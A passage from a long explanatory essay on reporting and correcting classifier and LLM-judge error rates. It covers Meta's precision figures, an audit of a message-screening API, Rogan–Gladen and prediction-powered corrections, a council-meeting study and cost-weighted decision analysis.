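Davy's statement that Meta releases no estimate of its precision is out of date. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first figures in December 2025: more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put them at around 91% and 92% at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of the posts the company has acted on. Two people may review the same post, and if they disagree, a third decides, so Meta found a workable way to handle ambiguous posts.

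These figures are global averages, so they can't be used to answer Davy's question about nudity. Averaging can also obscure short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a short time in the last quarter of 2025. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) defines a separate estimate of the number of wrongful removals, which better indicates how many people such failures affect. Meta's *Cross-Policy Data* lists the number of removals, their precision and the number of false positives, but still omits recall.

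One objection to publishing error rates is that readers will misunderstand them, and Meta's figures could easily mislead them. Meta reports that about one in ten of its removals is a mistake, and that it wrongly removes fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. Both figures describe the same mistakes, but the second sounds a hundred times better because Meta removes less than 1% of posts. Specialists also make mistakes with these numbers. Axelsson printed two-thirds as 0.66% in 1999, and Meta, in an example defining precision, wrote that 98% to 99% precision means 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 posts were "incorrectly" identified as violations, when it should have written "correctly".

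Readers who have only a single accuracy score can still make such mistakes. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, a result that Axelsson admits surprised him. Counts make the reason easier to see. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 9,999 who are healthy. Developers can present error rates the same way, by giving the number of correct and wrong flags per million items at a stated prevalence. A reader told only that a test is "99% accurate" has to guess that the figure applies equally to the sick and the healthy before doing the calculation.

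### How much a clean test proves

A published error rate is an estimate from a sample, and if errors are rare, the sample contains few of them. Suppose a safety filter flags none of 300 harmless messages. Its true false-positive rate could still be well above zero. If the messages are independent and the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* messages is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

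$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 300 trials and no false alarms, the limit is 1%, so the data are compatible with one false alarm in every 100 harmless messages. If the filter catches 90% of harmful messages and 1% of all messages are harmful, slightly more than half of its flags would be wrong at that false-alarm rate. To show that a detector met Axelsson's target of 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 harmless events without a false alarm.

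The usual textbook margin of error is useless here. It is 1.96 times the square root of *f̂*(1 − *f̂*)/*n*, where *f̂* is the observed rate, so with no errors it is zero and the interval shrinks to a point. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat f + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With no errors in *n* trials, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), or about 1.3% for 300 trials. This is higher than the 1% given by the 3/*n* rule, mainly because the Wilson interval is two-sided and is designed to leave a 2.5% chance, instead of 5%, that the true error rate is above its upper limit.

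Both methods assume independent trials. If a tester writes one harmless message and 299 slight variations of it, the 300 results provide much less information than results from 300 unrelated messages would, so the true uncertainty is larger than either formula gives.

### A minimal report

Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) that developers publish a short document with each trained model, giving its intended uses, how they tested it and how it performs for different groups of people. Error rates fit naturally into a model card, but developers can publish a card without them. Tuteliq sells an API that other companies' software can call to screen messages for fraud and abuse on platforms with young users. According to Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, the company's model card describes a different version from the one customers use and gives no figure for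 the false-positive rate on harmless text.

Tuzhykov's audit of the version in use shows what a better report could contain. He tested six categories of harm. The English results for one of them, social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), fit into a short table.

| What to report | Social engineering, English |
|---|---|
| Both error rates, with 95% intervals | Miss rate 7.5% (4.0% to 13.6%); false-positive rate 4.3% (1.8% to 9.6%) |
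| Threshold | A case counts as flagged if the API recommends action, such as review by a moderator or blocking |
| Test population | 237 synthetic messages and conversations, with harmless ones that resemble harmful ones; release v5.20261011 |
| Prevalence | About half in the test; if it were 1% in use, about 18% of flags would be right, and possibly as few as 8% |
| Subgroups | Language, the speaker's role and the type of harmless message |

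The test had 2,332 cases across all categories and languages, and about half were harmful. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all but 54 of the cases, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus wrote the rest as a check. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini then labelled every case without seeing the intended label, and Tuzhykov reviewed the cases where it disagreed with that label or was unsure.

On the English cases, recall ranged from 84.9% to 94.1% by category, and the false-positive rate from 0% to 4.3%. Three categories had no false positives among 115 to 118 harmless cases each, but the Wilson interval for their false-positive rate extends to 3.2%. At that rate, only about one flag in five would be right if 1% of messages were harmful, whereas a buyer who saw only the 0% rate would calculate that every flag was right.

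The false-positive rate also depends heavily on which harmless messages are in the test. The API flagged 10 of the 171 messages (5.8%) that Tuzhykov's generators made by removing the harmful elements from a harmful message and changing little else. It flagged 8 of 624 ordinary messages (1.3%) on the same topics as the harmful ones, such as a genuine warning from a bank. It flagged none of the other 358, which were educational texts, accounts of past incidents and unrelated everyday messages. The overall rate of 1.6% therefore reflects the mix that Tuzhykov chose. He expects a lower rate in ordinary traffic, which is plausible, but only 99 of the test cases were unrelated everyday messages. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no false positives in 99 cases can't rule out a rate of 3%.

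The results for gambling harm show why the report should include the threshold. The API's risk score perfectly separated the harmful English cases from the harmless ones (an AUC of 1), yet the API recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful cases. A buyer who saw only the AUC would expect no misses. If buyers knew about these misses, they could try a different threshold for the score.

Tuzhykov also reported both rates for each language group, including Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian.

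| Group | Cases | Recall (95% interval) | False-positive rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,410 | 88.6% (86.1–90.7) | 1.3% (0.7–2.4) |
| Ukrainian | 337 | 92.6% (87.8–95.6) | 4.3% (2.1–8.7) |
| Ukrainian, translated from English | 238 | 94.1% (88.3–97.1) | 0.8% (0.1–4.6) |
| Surzhyk | 95 | 97.9% (89.1–99.6) | 0.0% (0.0–7.6) |
| Mixed Ukrainian and Russian | 84 | 95.2% (84.2–98.7) | 0.0% (0.0–8.4) |
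| Mixed Ukrainian and English | 85 | 100.0% (91.6–100.0) | 2.3% (0.4–12.1) |
| Ukrainian in Latin script | 83 | 97.6% (87.7–99.6) | 0.0% (0.0–8.6) |

The API doesn't seem to miss more in Ukrainian than in English, although Tuteliq still lists Ukrainian as a beta language. Of the 238 translated pairs, it got four right only in English and seven right only in Ukrainian. The higher false-positive rate on original Ukrainian text comes from seven false alarms, all on messages with the harmful elements edited out, so the way those messages were written may explain it. The rate of zero for Surzhyk is no evidence that the API is safer there, since the interval includes rates above the 4.3% for Ukrainian.

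Recall differed more between types of speaker. It was 95.1% for messages from perpetrators and 89.9% for messages from victims describing ongoing harm, but only 63.6% for messages from third parties reporting harm to someone else. A platform that relies on bystanders would miss more than a third of their reports, and neither the overall recall nor the breakdown by language would show this. Tuzhykov sent the third-party reports without the API settings intended for them, so a customer who uses those settings might see a different rate.

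The audit has weaknesses that its intervals don't account for. Tuzhykov was the only human reviewer, and language models wrote every case. Recall was 93.6% on the cases Claude wrote and 89.5% on Gemini's, but the API caught only 19 of Qwen's 28 harmful cases, or 67.9%. That sample is small, but it suggests the main results may be too optimistic for text from other sources, including people.

Tuteliq engaged ImproveIT Solutions for the study, which ImproveIT commissioned and paid for. Tuteliq could correct factual errors in the manuscript but had no editorial control. Tuzhykov shares the test cases on request but not the API's answer to each one, which Tuteliq treats as confidential. Checking the results therefore requires running the cases again, but Tuteliq was releasing new versions almost daily during the study. Even on the same version, 3.2% of the cases got a different decision in at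 least one of three runs.

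## The case for correcting the result that uses the labels

If a platform reports the message classifier's 585 flags as 585 harmful messages and prints the error rates underneath, it has been open about the mistakes, but its count is still almost six times too high. The third view is that the platform should use those rates to calculate a better count and publish that with its uncertainty.

Researchers rarely correct their results for classifier errors, even when they have the error rates. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that had used trained classifiers to label texts. Of these, 85% reported measures such as recall or precision, but only 19% stated that the classifier had mislabelled texts, and only one study corrected for it. The reviewers weren't trying to cover the whole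 field, but one in 48 is very low when most of the researchers had the information they needed to make a correction.

### From the observed share to the true share

Suppose a language model judges whether another system's answers are correct, and the developer reports the share it accepts. Let θ be the share of answers that are truly correct, *q*<sub>1</sub> the judge's recall (the share of correct answers it accepts) and *q*<sub>0</sub> its specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects). Correct answers that the judge accepts make up *q*<sub>1</sub>θ of the total, and wrong answers that it accepts make up (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)(1 − θ). The observed share, *p*, is the sum of the two:

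$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta) = (q_1+q_0-1)\,\theta + (1-q_0)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which makes the apparent score *p* equal to 0.6θ + 0.3, where θ is the true score. A system with a true score of 40% appears to score 54%, and one with a true score of 60% appears to score 66%. The systems are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 12. This judge overstates every score below 75% and understates every score above it. At 75%, the wrong answers it accepts and the correct answers it rejects cancel out.

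The ranking can also be wrong if the judge's error rates differ between systems. Suppose one system writes its wrong answers so fluently that the judge's specificity falls to 0.6 for that system alone. Its observed score is then 0.5θ + 0.4, so a true score of 55% appears as 67.5%, above the system whose true score of 60% appears as 66%.

Solving the formula for θ gives the correction:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

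Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For the observed 54%, it gives 0.24 / 0.6, or 40%. For the fluent system, it gives 0.275 / 0.5, or 55%, as long as the developer uses that system's own specificity of 0.6. With the usual 0.7, the result is 62.5%, and the fluent system still comes first. One shared pair of error rates therefore can't correct a comparison when the error rates differ between systems. Whoever runs a leaderboard would need human labels for answers from each system on it.

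For the message classifier, the correction recovers the true count of 100 from the 585 flagged messages. But when the category is rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can make the corrected count badly wrong. If the true rate were 4% and the platform believed it was 5%, the classifier would flag 486 messages and the corrected count would be about minus 16.

### How uncertain the corrected figure is

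Developers usually have to estimate a judge's error rates from a calibration sample, so the corrected score inherits the uncertainty in those estimates. If the judge labels *n* test answers, and people have labelled *m*<sub>1</sub> correct and *m*<sub>0</sub> wrong answers for calibration, the variance is approximately:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

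Running the judge on more answers reduces only the term containing *n*, and reducing the rest of the uncertainty requires people to label more answers.

On 1,000 test answers, the system with a true score of 40% gets an uncorrected score of 54%, with a 95% interval of about ±3 points that excludes the true score. Correcting the score with a calibration sample of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers gives about 40% on average, with an interval of ±11 points. If the judge labels a million answers, the uncorrected interval narrows to ±0.1 points around the wrong number, while the corrected one narrows only to about ±10.

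Lee and colleagues build their interval from this variance, with small adjustments for modest-sized calibration samples. They simulated the same judge at 21 different true scores, 10,000 times each. Their interval contained the true score about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few of the true scores.

Lee and colleagues' example makes the number of human labels needed look too small. They say that about 200 calibration items are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide when the judge accepts 30% of answers. But this judge would accept 30% of answers even if all of them were wrong, so the corrected score is about zero, and the interval is narrow because it can't extend below zero. At a true score of 40%, the same 200 items give an interval about 20 points wide, and narrowing it to 10 points would take about 770 items. Lee and colleagues also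 suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then collecting more of whichever kind of answer, correct or wrong, contributes more uncertainty. At a true score of 40%, their rule would divide the 200 items into 119 wrong answers and 81 correct ones, which only narrows the interval from ±9.8 points to ±9.3.

Someone with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the score from those labels alone. For a random sample of 200 answers and a true score of 40%, the margin of error is ±6.8 points, which is narrower than the corrected score's. Lee and colleagues calculated when correction is more precise, assuming that recall and specificity are equal and the judge can label unlimited answers. If recall and specificity are below about 85%, human labels alone are more precise at every true score. When both are 90%, correction is more precise for true scores between about 17% and 83%.

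They then checked real judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. None of the seven was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although stronger judges, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of model answers, even the smaller GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

Lee and colleagues tested correction on Chatbot Arena data, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge to estimate how often people preferred each of six models. They calibrated the correction on a random tenth of the human-labelled comparisons, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. Correction removed most of the bias overall and reduced it for all six models. The intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so they could be accurate without showing which of two similar models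 people preferred.

### Correcting from the disagreements

In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed another method, prediction-powered inference, which estimates the error in the final result without first estimating recall and specificity. Suppose a classifier labels 30% of 100,000 texts as toxic. People then label a random 500 of those texts and mark 24% as toxic, while the classifier marks 31% of the same 500. The classifier overcounts by seven percentage points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for all the texts is 30% − 7%, or 23%.

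The width of the interval depends on how often the classifier and the people disagree. Each of the 500 texts gets a score of −1 if the classifier raised a false alarm, +1 if it missed a toxic text, and 0 if it agreed with the people. The average score, −0.07, is the correction. The scores' variance is *d* − 0.07², where *d* is the share of texts they disagree on. Dividing this variance by 500 gives almost all the variance of the estimate, since the 100,000 machine labels add very little.

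A net overcount of 35 texts could come from many combinations of false alarms and misses:

| False alarms in 500 | Misses in 500 | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | 23% | ±2.3 points |
| 45 | 10 | 23% | ±2.9 points |
| 100 | 65 | 23% | ±5.0 points |

The 500 human labels alone would give an estimate of 24% ± 3.7 points. With 165 disagreements between the classifier and those labels, using the classifier makes the estimate less precise.

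A later version, known as PPI++, prevents this in large samples by giving the classifier a weight, λ. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, give the general formula. For a simple share, it is:

$$\hat\theta = \text{human share in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{machine share in all texts} - \text{machine share in sample})$$

In this example, the estimate is 24% + λ(30% − 31%). The classifier flags a slightly larger share of the sample than of the full collection, so the sample is probably a little more toxic than average, and the estimate from human labels should be lowered. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method's estimate of 23%, while setting it to 0 ignores the classifier. With 45 false alarms and 10 misses, the best λ is about 0.68, which gives 23.3% ± 2.5 points. With 100 false alarms and 65 misses, the best λ is about 0.17, and the interval is hardly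 narrower than with human labels alone.

Xu and Sun cite evidence that the gains from PPI++ are often small in practice. They suggest that predictions may be informative about some items and misleading about others, and that PPI++ averages over both by using a single weight. They construct a case in which the predictions rise with the true value in half of the data and fall with it in the other half. The best single weight is then zero, but using the predictions only in the half where they rise with the true value reduces the variance by up to 16%.

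### When the calibration sample differs from the new data

Prediction-powered inference is usually more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. With the earlier judge, a true score of 40% and human labels for 200 randomly chosen answers, its margin of error is about ±6 points, compared with ±9 for Rogan–Gladen. But it assumes that the judge's average error is the same in the calibration sample as in the new data, and that average depends on the share of answers that are correct.

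Suppose a team calibrated its judge on a set where 25% of answers were correct. The judge accepted 45% of all answers, an overcount of 20 points. The team then uses the same judge on a better system with a true score of 50%, and the judge accepts 60% of its answers. Subtracting 20 points gives 40%, which is 10 points too low. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6, or 50%, because the judge's recall and specificity haven't changed.

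Lee and colleagues draw on earlier comparisons of such methods, including work by Meertens and colleagues (2022) on official statistics. One method multiplies the share the classifier flags by its precision, then adds the positives expected among the rest. In the toxic-text example, with 45 false alarms and 10 misses, this gives 23.3%, the same as PPI++ with its best weight. For the improved system, though, it gives only 32%, because precision was 50% in the calibration sample and would be 75% on the new answers.

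Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a simulation. They kept the true score at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration sample, and only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. They write in the abstract that the method "remains unbiased under distribution shift", but this is true only of this kind of shift. If the new answers are longer or more fluent, and the judge accepts more wrong ones as a result, the correction fails as it did for the fluent system. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long answers, which requires human labels for each group.

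### Comparisons and regressions

Researchers often use regression to find out what goes with a label, such as whether popular comments are more toxic. A classifier with the same error rates in every group multiplies the difference between two groups' shares by *q*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1, just as 20 points became 12 above. TeBlunthuis and colleagues show that mistakes in labels can bias a regression in any direction if it has more than one explanatory variable, or if the mistakes are related to an explanatory variable. They explain that many researchers' conclusion, that mistakes can only hide a real relationship, holds for a simple regression with one explanatory variable and random errors.

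They demonstrate this with the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, on 448,000 comments from news sites that people had also labelled. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it was somewhat more likely to wrongly label a comment as toxic if the comment disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity (a correlation of 0.12). When they used Perspective's labels to study what predicts toxicity, they found that comments with more likes were slightly less toxic. They found no such relationship with the human labels. In another analysis, they found a relationship between likes and disclosing identity with the human labels, but not with Perspective's.

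Publishing Perspective's overall error rates wouldn't have prevented either mistake, because the problem was how its errors varied with the content of the comments. Separate error rates for comments with and without an identity disclosure would have been a useful warning, but readers would still have needed the data to recalculate the regression.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose a correction for such regressions called design-based supervised learning. Researchers first train a model to predict what a person would say about each text, from the classifier's label and anything else they know about the text. They then replace every label with an adjusted value:

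$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat g_i)$$

In this formula, *ĝ<sub>i</sub>* is the prediction for text *i*, and *Y<sub>i</sub>* is the human label. *R<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and *π<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the researchers choose that text for human labelling. The researchers then run their regression on the adjusted values.

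If nobody labeled a text, its adjusted value is the prediction. Suppose researchers randomly choose 100 of 10,000 texts for people to label, so *π<sub>i</sub>* is 0.01. For a text with a prediction of 0.8 that a person labels 0, the adjusted value is 0.8 − 100 × 0.8, or −79.2. That makes no sense as a label, but the text also represents 99 unlabeled texts, and the adjusted values are correct on average. Poor predictions make the final estimate less precise but don't bias it in large samples. To keep a text's own label from influencing its prediction, researchers divide the texts into groups and predict the labels in each group with a model trained on the other groups.

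The guarantee depends on knowing *π<sub>i</sub>*, which must also be greater than zero for every text. For example, a classifier might overcount toxicity by 20 points in 1,000 posts from heated arguments and by 2 points in 9,000 other posts, an average of 3.8 points overall. A team that labels 50 posts of each kind and takes a simple average would get 11 points and subtract too much. If the team recorded that it sampled 1 in 20 of the heated posts and 1 in 180 of the others, the weights would correct this. If it had picked posts that looked interesting, nobody could work out the right weights afterwards.

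In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals from a regression on them contained the true value only 40% of the time. The researchers also tested their method on 18 real datasets. In one, GPT-3 had labelled the topics of 10,000 bills from the US Congress, and the regression related the topics to the politicians who had proposed the bills. Only their method and the use of human labels alone gave low bias and reliable intervals. When the bills were evenly split between topics, their method's typical error was 14% lower than that of human labels alone, and 31% lower if GPT-3 saw five examples first.

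For the other 17 datasets, the task was to estimate how common each category was, using 100 human labels. Egami and colleagues were responding partly to other researchers' suggestion that 70% accuracy might be enough for some studies of whole populations. On a misinformation dataset, the estimate from a model with 77.6% accuracy was off by 9 points, and its 95% interval contained the true share 0.6% of the time. The corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its interval contained the true share 96% of the time.

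Correction didn't always bring the estimate closer to the truth. On a dataset of emotions, the uncorrected labels gave a typical error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.2 for the corrected estimate and 3.7 for human labels alone. The uncorrected labels had the smallest error because their bias mattered less than the random variation that comes with 100 human labels, but their intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time.

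The same thing happens with newer models. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested corrections to regressions using three datasets and three models, including Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when Qwen3-32B chose one category for each text. This error combines bias and random variation.

| Dataset | Human labels alone | Uncorrected | Prediction-powered | Design-based |
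|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion in news sentences | 12.35 | 12.27 | 12.40 | 11.51 |
| Hate speech | 5.23 | 3.26 | 6.25 | 4.81 |
| Protest events | 5.19 | 3.41 | 5.40 | 4.40 |

The uncorrected labels did best on hate speech and protest events, where people had labelled 300 and 450 texts. Prediction-powered inference, used here without the weight λ, did worse than human labels alone on all three datasets. A researcher with only Qwen's labels couldn't have known that its errors would do so little harm on hate speech and more on the news sentences. Bias also stays the same however many texts a model labels, while the error of a corrected estimate falls as people label more. On a given dataset the uncorrected figure may well be closer, so the better argument for correction is that it gives a trustworthy interval.

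Wang and Li also asked the models for a probability for each category. Using the full set of probabilities reduced the error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3% to 21% with prediction-powered inference and by 1% to 4% with the design-based method. Developers who show customers only the final category withhold information that would make corrections more precise.

Egami and colleagues designed their method for classifiers that measure the outcome of a regression. A classifier can also measure an explanatory variable, such as toxicity in a study of who gets more likes. TeBlunthuis and colleagues simulated both uses, each with random errors and with errors related to other variables, and tested four corrections. Their own method, which models the classifier's errors together with the relationship the researchers want to estimate, was effective in all four cases. Multiple imputation,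 which fills in the missing human labels many times over, was effective in three. Of the other two methods, one was effective in one case and the other in none. TeBlunthuis and colleagues designed both the simulations and the method that did best, so tests by other people would be more convincing.

### Who speaks at city council meetings

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2026) shows what a full correction involves. The researchers studied how much members of the public speak at council meetings, using recordings of 1,565 meetings in five US cities from 2017 to 2023. Software separated the 29,238 speakers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each one as an official or a member of the public from short audio clips. The researchers used the majority vote of three versions of this classifier.

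Research assistants labelled 1,761 speakers for comparison. The classifier identified 538 of the 692 members of the public, a recall of 77.7%, and wrongly labelled 63 of the 1,069 officials as public, a false-positive rate of 5.9%. It labelled 29.9% of all speakers as public, which the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects to 33.4%, with a 95% interval of 31.3% to 35.5%. Ignoring the classifier's errors would give an interval of only about ±0.5 points around 29.9%, which would exclude the corrected figure.

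Liu and colleagues also corrected the public's share of speaking time. One mislabelled official who talks for an hour distorts that share more than ten who speak briefly, so they weighted the error rates by speaking time. This lowered the false-positive rate to 3.9%. It also lowered recall to 70.6%, partly because the classifier did worst on members of the public who spoke longest.

| City | Public share of speakers, observed | Corrected | Public share of speaking time, observed | Corrected |
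|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbury Park | 29.3% | 32.6% | 19.2% | 23.0% |
| Brockton | 13.4% | 10.4% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Inglewood | 34.9% | 40.4% | 20.6% | 25.1% |
| Jersey City | 41.4% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 31.9% |
| New Brunswick | 28.6% | 31.6% | 27.7% | 35.7% |
| All | 29.9% | 33.4% | 18.7% | 22.2% |

Correction lowers the public's share of speakers in Brockton and raises it in the other cities, because this classifier overcounts the public when the true share is below about 21% and undercounts it when the share is higher. The gap between Brockton and Jersey City grows from 28 to 39 percentage points.

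Liu and colleagues conclude that the public's share of speaking time is lower than its share of speakers, and that correction doesn't change this. That is right for the five cities together, but in New Brunswick correction reverses the order, and the public makes up 31.6% of speakers and 35.7% of speaking time. The interval for speaking time there runs from 29.8% to 42.9%, so it's unclear which share is larger.

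The correction matters most for the change over time. Before correction, the public's share of speaking time fell from 23.9% in 2017–2019 to 15.7% in 2020–2021, when the pandemic moved many meetings online. Using one pair of error rates for all years would give a fall from roughly 30% to 18%. But Liu and colleagues estimated recall separately for each period, and it was 56.7% before the pandemic, 77.2% during it and 64.3% afterwards. With separate error rates, the share fell from 38.0% to 16.7%, a drop more than twice as large as in the raw data. The intervals are wide (26.7% to 52.3% before and 12.7% to 22.4% during), but they don't overlap. The corrected share for 2022–2023 is 19.8%, and its interval (10.5% to 30.6%) overlaps with the one from before the pandemic, so the evidence that participation stayed low is weaker than the evidence that it fell.

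Liu and colleagues describe their correction as a special case of design-based supervised learning, but they use Rogan and Gladen's formula, which relies on a different assumption. In later rounds of labelling, they chose meetings with a lot of public comment. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the classifier's error rates are the same in other meetings. They may not be, because the classifier uses neighbouring speakers as clues and can mistake a lone member of the public for an official when all the other speakers are officials. Design-based supervised learning could have corrected for the uneven sampling, but only if the researchers had set and recorded each speaker's chance of selection.

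### Where correction fails

Correcting a total doesn't change any individual label. The platform can work out that 495 of its 585 flags are false alarms, but not which ones, so the corrected count doesn't help a person whose message it wrongly removed. Egami and colleagues say their method doesn't cover uses that need a label for each document.

The correction also requires a classifier that is clearly better than chance. When recall and specificity add up to 1, the classifier flags the same share of positive and negative items, and the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by zero. When the sum is just above 1, the formula gives an estimate, but one too imprecise to be useful. For example, if recall and specificity are both 55%, the true share is 50%, and the calibration sample has 100 items of each kind, the interval is about ±69 percentage points.

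Correcting the results of a classifier with more categories takes more human labels, because every pair of categories can have its own error rate. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorts 1,000 papers into six grades and avoids the extreme ones. On average, it gave 312 papers a "weak accept" when the true number was 250. A calibration sample of 200 was enough to bring the estimate down to about 265. Nobody could collect enough labels to correct for every kind of mistake on ImageNet.

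Finally, all of these methods estimate how the human labellers would have labelled every item, including their mistakes. Liu and colleagues argue that disagreement among their research assistants means the classifier's true accuracy is higher than the measured 87.7%. That follows if the people and the classifier make unrelated mistakes, but the relabelling of ImageNet showed that a classifier can be marked correct for repeating its labellers' errors. The research assistants also had instructions to label a speaker as public if they were unsure. If this led them to label one official in 20 as public when the true public share was 30%, a perfect correction would still give 33.5%.

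## The case for measuring the decision instead of the classifier

A platform with a perfectly corrected count knows how many harmful messages it receives, but not whether removing the messages its classifier flags does any good. People who hold the fourth view want to measure that directly. They argue that even accurate error rates describe only the classifier, while the effect of acting on its flags depends on how much harm each mistake does and how people respond to a flag.

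### When a flag is worth raising

Let *C*<sub>FP</sub> be the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of a miss, in money, hours or any other unit. If an item has probability *p* of being positive, flagging it costs (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FP</sub> on average and leaving it alone costs *pC*<sub>FN</sub>. Flagging is cheaper when:

$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

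If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the operator should flag everything with a probability above 5%, even though 19 out of 20 flags close to that threshold will be wrong. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. This rule requires accurate probabilities, meaning that about 5% of the items given a probability of 5% are positive.

Accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, but it is still the most common measure. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the three, more than half of the papers on two-category classifiers reported accuracy.

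The assumption of equal costs can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose two systems each check 10,000 items, of which 100 are positive:

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 99 | 495 |
| Misses | 20 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 98.8% | 95.0% |

Y misses 15 fewer harmful messages but raises 396 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if one miss is worse than 26.4 false alarms (396 / 15). If a moderator needs two minutes to clear up a false alarm, 26.4 of them take about 53 minutes. Anyone who would spend an hour of a moderator's time to stop one harmful message should therefore choose Y, despite its lower accuracy.

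The same arithmetic shows when neither system is worth using. Flagging nothing is better if a miss is less than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm, and flagging everything is better if a miss is more than 1,881 times as bad.

### Net benefit

In 2006, Vickers and Elkin introduced decision-curve analysis, which makes this comparison for medical tests and prediction models. A doctor or patient first chooses a threshold probability, *p<sub>t</sub>*, the lowest risk at which they would want treatment. As *Decision curve analysis* explains, this number determines both who counts as positive and how heavily to weigh each false positive:

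$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Someone who wants treatment at a 10% risk accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so a false positive counts as a ninth of a true positive. For systems X and Y, the net benefit per 10,000 items is:

| Threshold probability | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | X | Y | Flag everything | Flag nothing |
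|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 78 | 85 | −102 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 69 | 40 | −1,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −19 | −400 | −9,800 | 0 |

At 10%, X is worth as much as a system that catches 69 positives without any false alarms. At 50%, where a missed positive is as bad as a false alarm, both systems are worse than flagging nothing. This table keeps each system's settings fixed, while a full decision curve moves the classifier's threshold to match each reasonable value of *p<sub>t</sub>* and plots the results.

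*Decision curve analysis* gives the example of two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One has a higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61), but its probabilities are somewhat inaccurate. A doctor can't tell from either fact which model leads to better decisions about biopsies, but can compare the models' net benefits directly.

### Waiting for another alarm

An operator can wait after the first flag before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers how long a company should wait after an alarm about one of its users. Since few users are hackers, acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The paper derives the best waiting time and a short-sighted policy that is easier to apply. In simulations, the short-sighted policy behaved much like the best one and did better than acting after a fixed number of alarms.

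Waiting helps because two alarms are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose 1% of users are hackers, and a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate checks each user repeatedly. After one alarm, the chance that the user is a hacker is 15%. After two it is 77%, and after three it is 98%. But only 81% of hackers would set off an alarm on both of the first two checks, and the others would have more time to do damage. These figures assume that the alarms are independent. If an employee sets off the detector every night because she works unusual hours, the repeated alarms add little evidence that she is a hacker.

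### Good agreement and poor choices

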